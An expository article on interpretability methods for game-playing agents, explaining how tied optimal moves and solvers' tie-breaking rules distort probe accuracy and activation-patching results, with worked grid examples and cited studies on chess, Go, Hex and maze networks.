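# When the best move is not unique and the agent is not optimal: limits of solver labels in interpreting game-playing agents

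## What does a solver tell a researcher about a trained agent?

Interpretability research on game-playing agents, which are programs that choose moves, studies what a neural network does between reading a position and choosing a move. A trained agent learned its choices from examples or from many practice games, so no programmer wrote down its reasons. Researchers instead examine its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. For many positions, a separate program called a solver can compute the best move, the best plan or the value of the position, exactly or to a very high standard, and researchers can look for that answer in the agent's activations. Finding it suggests that the agent works out good play for itself, and failing to find it suggests that the agent does something cruder, but either inference can be wrong even when the solver is perfect.

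### One position and its best moves

In a simple example, an agent moves around an empty room of nine squares, with columns a, b and c and rows 1, 2 and 3. It stands on b1, in the middle of the bottom row, and has to reach a goal on c3, the top right corner. Each move takes it one square up, down, left or right and loses it one point. A position, written s, contains everything that affects the rest of the game, which here is the agent's square, the goal's square and the outline of the room. From b1 the agent can go up to b2, right to c1 or left to a1.

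A policy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, in every position. The value of a position under a policy is the total reward that the agent collects from there on if it follows that policy. The optimal value V\*(s) is the highest value that any policy can reach, and it satisfies a recursive equation:

V\*(s) = max over moves a of [ R(s,a) + V\*(f(s,a)) ]

R(s,a) is the immediate reward for the move and f(s,a) is the position to which it leads. (In a game between two players who alternate, the plus sign becomes a minus, because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player who has just moved.) Write Q\*(s,a) for the quantity in brackets. The optimal set is then

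Opt(s) = { a : Q\*(s,a) = V\*(s) }

and k(s) is the number of moves in it. From b2 and from c1 the goal is two steps away; from a1 it is four. So Q\* is −1 − 2 = −3 for up, −3 for right and −1 − 4 = −5 for left. The optimal value is −3, the optimal set is {up, right}, and k = 2. The value is unique and the best move is not. A solver that has to return a single move needs a tie-breaking rule, and one that prefers sideways moves to vertical ones will return "right" here every time.

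The optimal set also depends on what the solver measures. If reaching the goal earns one point and taking longer carries no penalty, all three moves from b1 are equally good, since the agent can still get to c3 after any of them. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) checked trained agents against two solvers that differ in this way. Its Connect Four solver returns the outcome of a position and the number of moves to the end, so it can rank a quick win above a slow one. Its solver for Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, returns only the outcome and plays arbitrarily when every move loses.

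### Kinds of solver and their appeal

An endgame tablebase stores the exact result of every chess position that has only a few pieces left. For some small games, a researcher can build such a table for the whole game. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, marked each completely filled board as a win, draw or loss, then worked back one move at a time to the empty board. This procedure does not distinguish fast wins from slow ones, so Böck added a search for the quickest win. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) records only win, draw or loss for Connect Four and uses a fixed tie-breaking rule to choose the canonical move.

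Researchers usually solve single-player puzzles with A\* search, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to extend the most promising partial plans first. If the estimate never exceeds the true distance, the first complete plan that the search selects is a shortest one. No exact method is practical for most chess positions, so researchers use a strong engine such as Stockfish, which looks many moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a neural network. Its answers are far better than a human's, but they are not proven correct.

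Solvers are among the best sources of labels for a researcher who needs a very large number of labelled positions. The Connect Four solver that Boige and colleagues used evaluates any position in under a second and most in under a tenth of a second. A solver also provides an absolute standard, whereas match results and ratings only measure an agent against particular opponents. A researcher can use it to compute the agent's regret, V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a), which in the room is 0 for up, 0 for right and 2 for left. The claim that a move forces a win is true or false regardless of anyone's judgement, whereas somebody has to define a concept such as "king safety" in chess. Some games have no practical exact solver, and Boige and colleagues had none for Othello or for Go on a 9×9 board.

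### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small model that predicts a label from a network's activations. To build one for the room, a researcher runs the agent on many positions, with the agent and the goal on varying squares, records the activations h of one layer, and labels each position with the solver's move. A linear probe computes a score w·h for each possible move, where w is a list of weights learned for that move, and predicts the move with the highest score. The researcher then tests the probe on positions that it did not see in training, usually by accuracy, the share of correct predictions. If one label is much more common than the rest, a probe can get high accuracy by always predicting it. This problem arises in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, because the agent never steps on most squares. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement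 Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore used the macro F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms for each label and then averages over the labels.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In the room, suppose that the network's input gives the column x and the row y of the agent and the goal as numbers from 1 to 3. A linear probe can then score "right" as 3(x of goal − x of agent), "up" as (y of goal − y of agent), and "left" and "down" as the negatives of these. The move with the highest score is always the sideways-first solver's move, because any difference in columns counts for at least 3 and a difference in rows for at most 2. A linear probe can therefore reach 100% on the raw input without the network, so 100% on the agent's activations would be no evidence that the agent computes anything about routes. Researchers can check for this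 with a raw-input baseline, which is the same kind of probe trained on the position itself.

The other common baseline is a probe on a randomly initialised network with the agent's architecture. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to predict where the best line's third move would land. It reached 92% on the trained network and 15% on an untrained copy, so the probe alone could not explain the higher accuracy. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a further check for language models, which is to assign each word a random label, train the same probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. A probe that does nearly as well on random labels is memorising. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) notes that it is less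 clear how to extend this check from words to whole sentences. Board positions seem to raise the same difficulty because they seldom recur.

Even a probe score well above its baselines shows only that the network contains the information, not that it uses it. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson measured how much a concept matters to play by retraining Stockfish's network without any positions showing that concept, then having it play the regular version. Removing positions where only one side has a pair of bishops lowered the rating by about 22 points, and removing those where only one side has a pair of knights lowered it by about 10. Yet probes on the regular network detected both concepts with nearly identical accuracy. Using an untrained network as a baseline did not help them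 tell important concepts from unimportant ones.

Low scores are even weaker evidence. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the standard view that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network. Pálsson and Björnsson tested a linear probe on an autoencoder, a network that compresses a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuilds it. The probe got worse at finding the white queen in the compressed layer, although the rebuilt board showed that the information had passed through.

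### Changing activations to see what follows

Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing its activations and observing the output. One method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. Suppose that the agent plays right from b1 when the goal is on c3 and left when the goal is on a3. The researcher runs it with the goal on a3, saves one layer's activations, then runs it with the goal on c3 and replaces that layer's activations with the saved ones. If the agent now plays left, its choice depended on information about the goal in that layer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching from an altered position into the original one tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while patching from the original into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore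 the behaviour. The results can differ when two components both carry the goal's location and either is enough to produce the behaviour. Patching only one of them from the altered position then changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time this way will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average. It is cruder than patching because it removes everything the component carried. Setting activations to zero may also give the network values that never occur in normal use, a risk that *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, flags. In steering, the researcher instead sets or adds activations to produce a behaviour chosen in advance.

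*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) used both patching and steering on an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. Eleven of the agent's channels (grids of activations that roughly map onto the maze) seemed to mark the cheese's location. Replacing their activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's preferred move at a key junction in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Setting one of 32,768 activations to a large positive number often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze.

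Results like these support a circuit claim, which is a claim that certain parts of a network carry out a stated computation. A researcher can identify the right parts but describe their computation wrongly or incompletely. Mini and colleagues found that moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more strongly than editing all eleven channels did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Researchers rely on solvers for circuit claims when they use the best move to score an intervention. Jenner and colleagues, for example, measured each patch by how much it lowered the odds the network gave to the best move.

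### What is best, what the agent does and what it computes

A solver label identifies which moves are best. It does not establish what the agent will do or what it computes while choosing a move. On b1, there are cases where each of these three differs from the other two, and cases where all three differ.

An agent can make a best move without computing a route or taking account of where the goal is. For example, an agent that always heads for the top right corner, because the goal was always there in training, goes right from b1, which is a best move. The maze agent studied by Mini and colleagues behaves somewhat like this. The cheese was always near the top right corner in training, and when the cheese and the corner lie in different directions, the agent sometimes ignores the cheese and goes to the corner. An agent's values can also be wrong when its moves are good. Boige and colleagues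 point out that an agent that misjudges every position by the same amount still picks the best move each time.

Another agent plans the route a1, a2, a3, b3, c3 and walks it. Its moves match its plan, but neither is optimal, because the route takes five steps and three would be enough. A third agent computes the short route through b2, which matches the solver, but later layers of its network suppress that result and it steps left, which doesn't match the solver.

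A behavioural label, taken from the agent's own later moves, records what the agent does. For example, Bush and colleagues labelled each Sokoban square by the direction from which their agent would next step onto it, which they could know only after the episode ended. Researchers have to infer what the agent computes from probes and interventions, because no label records it, and they sometimes choose positions that make the inference easier. Jenner and colleagues kept only chess puzzles with a single winning first move that their network also found. They reasoned that when the network missed the move, they had no reason to expect it to represent the optimal line, and they would not have known which other line to look for.

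Mistaking one of the three for another leads to two kinds of error. A false negative is concluding that an agent lacks a plan or computation it has, and a false positive is concluding that it has one it lacks. The table shows how each error could arise on b1 with a solver that returns "right".

| Cause | False negative | False positive |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | The agent plans to go up first, on an equally short route, and the researcher counts a miss | The researcher accepts either best move, and an agent that picks among the three at random is right two times in three |
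| Different or partial planning | The agent plans the five-step route, and a probe for the three-step route finds nothing | The agent looks one step ahead, and the researcher credits it with the whole route |
| Override of a computed answer | The agent works out the short route but steps left, and the researcher infers from the move that it had no such plan | A probe finds the short route, and the researcher claims that it drives a move which other parts of the network chose |
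| Agreeing heuristic | A simple rule accounts for every move, and the researcher dismisses a plan that the agent also forms | The agent heads for the top right corner, and the researcher takes its move for the result of a search |

Ties are the only one of these causes that doesn't require a flaw in the agent. A perfect player that breaks ties in favor of vertical moves will always disagree with this solver's label on b1.

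## How often do several moves tie for best, and do strong agents play one of them?

In the empty room, the agent has two best moves whenever the goal lies in a different column and a different row, as on b1. Wherever the agent stands, four of the eight other squares meet that condition, so half of all positions have a tie. In an empty room of n by n squares, the share is (n − 1)²/(n² − 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 78% for an 8×8 room and 82% for a 10×10 room. Far more routes can tie than single moves. A goal five columns and five rows away has 252 shortest routes, although no square on any of them offers more than two best moves.

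Chess and Go have no such formula, and studies that compare agents with solvers seldom report how many of their positions have a single best move. That number also depends on the measure the solver uses to rank moves.

### Rival measures of the best move

Chess tablebases use at least three measures. The simplest records only whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss. Distance to mate is the number of moves until checkmate if the winner takes the shortest route and the loser holds out as long as possible. Distance to zeroing comes from the fifty-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* explains that the Syzygy tablebases give the fastest winning capture, pawn move or mate, rather than the fastest mate. This protects a win from the fifty-move rule but leads to some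 odd-looking moves.

The three measures can give different results even in a simple position. In one example, White has a king on c6, a rook on b1 and a pawn on h2, and Black has only a king on a8. It is White's turn, and White has 23 legal moves.

| Measure | Best moves | k(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Win, draw or loss | Every move except rook to b7 | 22 |
| Distance to mate | King to c7 | 1 |
| Distance to zeroing | Pawn to h3, pawn to h4 | 2 |

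Rook to b7 is the only blunder, because it leaves Black with no legal move while not in check, which is a draw by stalemate. King to c7 forces the black king to a7, and the rook then mates on a1. Either pawn move keeps the win and immediately resets the fifty-move count, but delays the mate. A researcher who takes labels from distance to zeroing would therefore mark King to c7, which leads to the fastest mate, as a mistake.

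In Sokoban, a solver can minimise pushes or total steps, which include pushes. Suppose one plan needs 4 pushes and 10 walking steps, while another needs 6 pushes and 3 walking steps. The first uses fewer pushes, but the second takes fewer total steps (9 against 14), and the two plans may well begin in different directions.

In Go, the number of moves that tie for best depends on whether the goal is to win or to win by as much as possible. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) describes an endgame in which Black, to move, loses by half a point with perfect play. All of Black's moves lose, so they tie if only the winner matters, but some lose by more points than others. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, played a move as Black that let an exact solver win by one and a half points. When the two swapped colours, the solver found a move that held the loss to half a point.

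Likewise, every legal move in a lost position counts as optimal when the solver records only outcomes, as Boige and colleagues' Hex solver does. These positions raise an agent's score whatever it plays, so a careful comparison leaves them out.

### Why training leaves ties open

An agent rewarded only for winning gets the same reward for a quick win as for a slow one. AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for training game-playing agents, uses this kind of reward. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses both to explore possible continuations. The network then learns from the search's choices and from the results of games against itself. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde et al., 2022) points out that AlphaZero's training objective has no term that encourages winning sooner. The objective penalises wrong predictions of the winner, differences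 between the network's suggested moves and the search's, and large weights.

The search does not settle ties either. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, give the usual rule, under which each step of the search goes to the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + C · P(a|s) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the search's running estimate of the move's value, P(a|s) is the probability that the network gives it, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and C is a constant. If several moves all win and Q is 1 for each of them, only the last term separates them. The search then keeps returning to whichever move has the fewest visits relative to its probability, so the visits end up roughly in proportion to P. The network is then trained to predict these visit counts. A network that splits its probability 80 to 20 between two winning moves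 therefore gets roughly 80 to 20 as its training target. Any other split would also reproduce itself, so an accidental preference from early in training can last. AlphaZero adds random noise to P during self-play, which may shift the split, but not in any particular direction.

A discount removes some of these ties. If each move of delay multiplies the reward by 0.99, a win in three moves is worth 0.970 and a win in five is worth 0.951. Two moves that each lead to a win in three still tie, and a gap of 0.019 is small enough for errors in the network's estimates to hide it. A step penalty has the same limits. If an agent starts in the middle of a corridor five squares long, with a coin at each end and a point lost for each step, collecting both coins takes 2 + 4 = 6 steps whichever coin it collects first. Different orders of completing independent subgoals often take the same number of steps,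 so they tie however heavily the designer penalises delay.

An agent rewarded only for winning does have a reason to hurry if it sometimes makes mistakes. The optimal value Q\* leaves this out because it assumes perfect play after the move. An agent with a 1% chance of throwing away the win on each move will convert a three-move win 97% of the time and a fifty-move win about 61% of the time. Moves leading to these two wins have the same Q\*, but they are not tied for that agent, and its own games will contain some evidence of the difference. This evidence gets weaker as the agent improves, so a very strong agent may have the least reason to finish quickly.

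### Strong agents against exact solvers

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022), the largest of these comparisons, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, on nine types of endgame with three or four pieces. It used every distinct legal position in which the choice of move could change the result, about 20.7 million. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that kept the win was correct however much it delayed mate.

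By that standard Leela was nearly perfect. Its strong network, playing without search, chose a wrong move in 0.23% of the positions. With a search of 400 simulations per move, it made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. But the standard is lenient. An early network, only 60 updates from random play, chose a correct move in about 90% of the positions, which suggests that many of them have plenty of correct moves. A random player's score would show how many, but Haque and colleagues do not give it. They also do not say how often Leela keeps a win while moving further from mate, or whether it would then run into the fifty-move rule.

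Search usually corrected the network's mistakes, but sometimes it introduced them. In one position, moving the king to b5 wins and moving it to d6 only draws. The network gave the winning move a slightly higher probability, 7.3% against 7.0%. But its separate estimate of who would win was slightly higher for the position after d6, and a short search relies heavily on that estimate, so Leela switched to the drawing move. A longer search reached later positions, which the network evaluated more accurately, and Leela switched back. In another position, searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a drawing move over a winning pawn move that the network had rated higher. Leela settled on the winning move only from about 2,700 simulations onwards. Anyone who studies the network's activations should therefore record the network's own move, since the full program's move may be better or worse.

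Later work made the chess test harder. Haque's (2021) thesis of the same title had already included five-piece endgames, and *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that some of these were far too hard for even the strongest network with a deep search. It also describes a follow-up, *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023), which measured how much value each wrong move lost. This measure is closer to the regret defined earlier than to a simple count of mistakes.

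Go has no endgame tablebases, so Husna and Müller used a solver for endgames that split into independent local fights. They started from 22 published problems and a modified version of each, in which walls of safe stones separate the fights. They generated 126 more positions by playing out some of the modified problems perfectly, and another 371 from simplified versions of one large problem. KataGo's move counted as correct if it matched any of the solver's optimal moves. The results below are averages over five runs with KataGo's strong network.

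| Positions | Network alone | With a search of 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 from perfect games | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 from the simplified problem | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The number of winning moves probably explains part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Husna says that most of the original and modified problems have one or two winning moves, while positions in the two larger sets often have four to ten. This is the closest thing to a published count of ties in these comparisons, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ties, because positions in the larger sets also tend to have fewer points left to fight over, which makes them easier in other ways.

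KataGo did not always play a winning move even when there were several. One of the modified problems has four, and KataGo's estimates did not distinguish them from the losing moves. It found one of the four after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing move as the search went deeper. Across the harder sets, the strong network's success rate first rose with more search and then began to fall.

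Husna and Müller also scored the same moves by a stricter measure. Their solver computes each move's incentive, which in combinatorial game theory expresses how much the move improves the position. If one incentive dominates all the others, any move with that incentive is optimal, but moves with weaker incentives may lead to the same final result. On 345 positions from the simplified problem, KataGo's strong network always chose a move that kept the best result, but it chose one with the best incentive only 72.8% of the time. A search of 100 visits raised that to 73.8%. So in more than a quarter of these positions, a solver that returned only the move with the best incentive would have marked a good move as wrong. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo has learned to find any win but not the small differences in strength between moves, as one would expect from the way training treats ties.

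An agent that scores well on single positions can also still lose games, because one mistake is enough. KataGo played the solver from 120 of the perfect-game positions and won 109 games (90.8%), where perfect play would have won all 120. (The paper gives KataGo's search in these games as 500 visits per move, while Husna's thesis gives 100.) KataGo won all 333 games that started from the simplified problem.

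Kong and colleagues found a much wider gap in a newer comparison, using agents trained on a smaller scale. They trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and on Chomp, in which players take turns biting off part of a rectangular board and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. In 60 Connect Four games against itself, the standard agent chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time and missed at least once in every game. On 56 positions reached by random play, the figure fell to 59%. On two rectangular Chomp boards, the agent matched the solver on 61% and 47% of the moves that could be scored.

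These percentages do not all measure the same thing. In Chomp, any move that leaves the opponent in a lost position counts as best, so the failures are real errors. The Connect Four solver ranks faster wins above slower ones, so a certain but slower win counts as a miss. Some unknown part of the Connect Four shortfall may therefore be slower wins, which Haque and colleagues would have counted as correct.

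Kong and colleagues also used the solver to train a version of the agent, adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the network for spreading its probability evenly over all the optimal moves. The designers therefore decided how the agent should treat ties, which is unusual. On the larger Chomp board, this agent matched the solver on every scored move in all 60 games but failed to match it in 6 of 35 positions reached by random play. In Connect Four, its match rate rose only to 84.9%.

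### How agents behave when every option wins

The Hex agent that Lovering and colleagues studied shows that an agent with a choice of equally good moves may pick one that wastes its turn. In Hex, a dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result whichever player fills it, and a captured cell is one that effectively already belongs to one player. Filling either wastes a move. The agent was strong, winning 92% of the games in which it moved first against MoHex, an established Hex program. Yet it filled dead or captured cells in 25% of the tests that checked for this.

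Playing in a dead cell amounts to passing. This is harmless if the player would win even after passing, or has already lost, but it can lose a close game. The 25% figure alone does not distinguish these cases. Lovering and colleagues' examples from the ends of games make it more plausible that the dead-cell moves were harmless. In one position, Black could win immediately, but over 100 runs of the search the agent more often favoured another move that guaranteed a win one turn later. In a second position, the agent had a certain win and took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Most of the available moves there had estimated values above 0.98, so the search had almost no basis for choosing between them. MoHex takes the shortest connection in such positions because its programmers added a rule for it.

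Lovering and colleagues found that the agent passed their tests less often when a pattern such as the "bridge" was only one of several ways to win. They attribute this to the agent taking longer routes, not to a failure to recognise that the bridge wins. They therefore built positions in which using the pattern was the only way to avoid defeat. Jenner and colleagues similarly ruled out alternative winning moves by using only puzzles with a single winning first move.

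Ties can also come from an agent's training labels. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each legal chess move. The networks play the move with the highest prediction, without search. The researchers recorded every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, whatever its length. They also divided the chance of winning into 128 equal bins, so the top bin starts at about 99.2%. By their conversion formula, any advantage of more than about 13 pawns falls into that bin.

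The result was a grandmaster-level player that sometimes failed to finish won games. In one game against a human, their smallest main network had a knight move that forced mate in three, but it played a different knight move that forced mate in five. Either move wins if the network follows it up, but the network has no record of its earlier moves and does no search to plan later ones, so it may start on a different way to win each turn. Ruoss and colleagues found that it could draw or even lose won games this way, as small chances of a mistake added up over a longer game.

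They addressed this by letting Stockfish make some of these decisions. When the network's top five moves all have predicted winning chances above 99% and Stockfish agrees, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks first. In those positions, the program's games show how Stockfish breaks ties, not how the network would.

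## What do ties do to probe scores and intervention results?

A solver's tie-breaking rule has nothing to do with the agent, but it can change a probe's score. Breaking ties at random can lower the score, and breaking them in a fixed order can raise it.

### The highest score a probe can reach

Suppose that an agent always plays a best move, and that a probe reads its coming move from the activations without a single error. A researcher scores the probe against a solver that picks a member of Opt(s) at random, with equal probability for each. In a position with k(s) best moves, the solver picks the agent's move with probability 1/k(s), however the agent chose it. The expected accuracy is therefore

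E[ 1/k(s) ]

where E stands for the average over the test positions. No other probe can do better, because nothing in the activations can predict a random pick among k moves more often than one time in k. A probe that names a best move which the agent will not play gets the same expected score, so random labels cannot show which of the best moves the agent is about to choose.

This ceiling depends on how the number of best moves varies across positions, not just on its average. If half of the positions have one best move and half have nine, the average is five, but the ceiling is (1 + 1/9)/2, or about 56%, rather than 20%. In Go endgames like those Husna studied, many positions have four to ten winning moves, and the ceiling for those positions would be between 10% and 25%. An agent that sometimes plays bad moves lowers the score further, because a probe that correctly reads a bad move won't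 match the label.

A solver that breaks ties in a fixed order imposes no such ceiling. A probe that perfectly reads an optimal agent's move matches the solver's label wherever there is a single best move, and in ties where the agent chooses the same move as the solver. Its score can be anything from the share of positions with a single best move up to 100%.

### A grid with twenty shortest paths

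An agent starts on a1, the bottom left corner of an open 4×4 grid, and must reach d4, the top right corner. Each of the 20 shortest paths consists of three moves right and three moves up in some order. The grid has 15 squares besides the goal. The only best move is right on the three in the top row and up on the three in the right-hand column. The other nine squares have two best moves each. The ceiling for random labels is therefore (6 × 1 + 9 × ½)/15 = 70%.

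The agent moves right whenever it can, and then up, which is optimal from every square. The table compares the accuracy of a perfect reading of its moves, counting each of the 15 squares once, with the accuracy of two guesses that don't use the network.

| How the solver labels ties | Perfect reading of the agent's moves | Best constant guess | Random guess among four directions |
|---|---|---|---|
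| At random | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| Up first | 40% | 80% | 25% |
| Right first | 100% | 80% | 25% |
| Set-valued: either move counts | 100% | 80% | 40% |

A probe that perfectly reads an optimal agent's next move scores 40% against labels that break ties in favor of "up", half the score of answering "up" on every square. A researcher who saw only the 40% could easily and wrongly conclude that the activations do not contain the agent's next move.

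The figures also depend on which squares the researcher samples. When the agent starts from a1, it moves only from a1, b1, c1, d1, d2 and d3 before reaching the goal. Three of these six squares have a tie, so sampling positions from the agent's own games raises the ceiling for random labels to 75% and the score against up-first labels to 50%.

Scores are much lower for whole paths than for single moves. If the solver draws one of the 20 shortest paths at random, it draws the agent's path 5% of the time. If it tosses a coin at each tied square, it produces the agent's path 12.5% of the time, because that path reaches the edge of the grid after three tosses and the remaining moves are forced. A path that alternates between right and up needs five tosses, so the same solver produces it only about 3% of the time. "Random tie-breaking" can mean either method, so a score on whole paths is hard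 to interpret unless the researcher specifies which one the solver used. With a goal five columns and five rows away, a random draw from the 252 shortest paths would match any given path 0.4% of the time.

### When the probe learns the solver's rule

Fixed tie-breaking can also produce the opposite error. On the grid, the up-first label is "up" on every square below the top row and "right" in the top row. If y is the row number, a linear probe that gives "up" a score of 3.5 − y and "right" a score of 0 reproduces this label on all 15 squares. If the agent's activations still contain its row, as they may well, a probe trained on up-first labels will score 100% on them. A researcher might then claim that the agent plans to go up the left side and along the top. In fact, it always goes along the bottom and up the right side, and the two routes share only the start and goal squares.

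A second probe, trained on right-first labels, would also score 100%. Each solver would seem to confirm its own route.

On an open grid, the raw-input baseline reveals the mistake, because a probe on the coordinates alone does just as well, but in a maze with walls it may not. Suppose a network computes how many steps remain after each possible move, which no linear probe could read from the picture of the maze. A probe on that network can add a small bonus to "up" before comparing the moves. On a grid, a move in the wrong direction adds at least two steps, so a bonus of less than two breaks the ties without changing any other choice. The probe then matches the up-first solver everywhere and easily beats probes on the raw input and on an untrained network. The network does compute the distances, but the preference for "up" comes from the probe's own training.

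On the nine tied squares of the open grid, the up-first probe predicts "up" every time, but the agent goes right every time. Overall accuracy doesn't show this disagreement because it compares the probe only with the solver. Comparing the probe's predictions with the agent's moves on just the tied squares would reveal it.

### Patching between two good moves

Interventions have the same weakness when researchers score them by the solver's move. Suppose a network gives two winning chess moves a probability of 50% each, and a patch changes this to 10% for the move the solver names and 90% for the other. The log-odds of the solver's move, ln(p/(1 − p)) where p is its probability, fall from 0 to −2.2, even though the network still plays a winning move every time.

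A fall of 2.2 is large for this research. In the main experiment by Jenner and colleagues, patching the most important square in the tenth layer lowered the log-odds of the best move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares they expected to matter less, patching the most influential one lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. Their puzzles have a single winning first move, so a switch between two winning moves cannot explain these results. In a dataset with ties, such a switch could produce an effect of the same size.

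Ties can also hide an effect. If the solver chooses at random between two winning moves, its label will match the move that the patch makes more likely in about half of the positions. The log-odds of the labelled move then rise by 2.2 in those positions and fall by 2.2 in the rest, so the average effect is about zero even though the patch changed the network's move probabilities in every position. With three winning moves, a patch can shift most of the probability from one to another without changing the probability of the third, which may be the one the solver chose.

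One fix is to add up the probabilities of all the best moves and take the log-odds of the total. Suppose the network starts with 49% on each of two winning moves and 2% on everything else, and the patch changes these to 9.8%, 88.2% and 2%. The total stays at 98% and its log-odds stay at 3.9. This measures whether the patch made the network play worse, but not whether it changed the network's plan, which is what some claims are about. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that editing activations could lock the agent into one of two equally valued options. A total over the best moves would show no effect in that case. To detect such a switch, a researcher has to track the probability of the move the agent preferred before the patch.

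### Mazes with loops

Shortest paths in a maze can tie only if the maze has loops, because without loops there is only one route between any two squares that doesn't double back.

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to write out the shortest path through a maze one square at a time. They tested their best model on 256 mazes of each of the two kinds, all 6×6.

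| Standard | Without loops | With loops |
|---|---|---|
| Path is identical to the label | 82.4% | 70.7% |
| Path never goes through a wall | 84.0% | 87.1% |

Loops lowered the model's score by about 12 points under the first standard but did not lower it under the second, where the apparent improvement of three points is within the sampling error for 256 mazes. The second standard is more lenient than a set-valued label because it also accepts paths that double back or take the longer way round a loop, so ties cannot account for the whole 16-point gap in the right-hand column. Doubling back probably accounts for little of it, since the gap is only 1.6 points in the mazes without loops. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the exact-match scores on looped mazes as a lower bound.

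The same problem appears in more recent work on Maze-Hard, a benchmark with long shortest paths and one labelled path per maze. *Loopholing All the Way* (2026) reports that one model, S-FLM, found a valid path in 77.7% of the mazes, but only 58.3% of these paths matched the labelled one, so exact match rejected the rest. In one maze, exact match rejected another model's path even though it and the labelled path both took 70 moves. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) shows a similar pair of 111 steps each, and therefore adds a score that accepts any shortest path. Its own model reaches 94.07% on this score.

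Not every wrong answer is a tie, however. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) examined all 36 failures from six runs of 1,000 Maze-Hard mazes each. Three were timeouts and 33 were wrong answers, none of which was a different shortest path. Thirty-one of the wrong answers were paths longer than the shortest one, 22 of them by two steps, the smallest possible detour on a grid. Most squares on these longer paths, typically about 90, lay on some shortest path, so the answers would have scored highly if graded square by square.

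Testing on mazes with loops can also reveal real failures that don't appear on loop-free mazes. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of DT-Net, a network that applies the same layers repeatedly and marks the squares of its path on a picture of the maze. Earlier researchers had trained it only on small mazes without loops. It solved every loop-free test maze up to 99×99, as long as the start was at a dead end as in training, but its accuracy dropped rapidly once the mazes had loops. Arbitrary labels cannot explain the drop, because Knutson and colleagues accepted any valid shortest path.

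They found a better explanation in dead-end filling, a procedure that repeatedly closes off any dead end other than the start and the goal. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the route. A loop has no dead end, so both of its sides stay open and the result is not a single path. DT-Net's output was identical to that of dead-end filling in 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including mazes where the procedure gives a wrong answer. But DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes without loops fell from 100% to 72% when the start had several open neighbours, although dead-end filling would have solved these mazes. Ties cannot explain this drop either, since each of these mazes has only one solution.

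Knutson and colleagues then retrained networks on mazes that included loops. Training with even a very small number of loops greatly improved overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. But the retrained networks performed worse on larger mazes, and the researchers could not identify any algorithm that the networks followed.

### Networks trained on a solver's ties

A network can learn a solver's tie-breaking rule if its training data contain it. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on records of A\* search. Each record lists the squares the search considered, in order, followed by the path it found. In one dataset the search broke ties in a fixed way, so every maze had only one correct record. The networks reproduced the whole record exactly in more than 90% of the test mazes, although many records were thousands of tokens (units of text) long. Fixed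 labels are a reasonable test for a network trained this way because it had to learn the solver's rule, whereas an agent that learned by playing for rewards was never trained to follow that rule.

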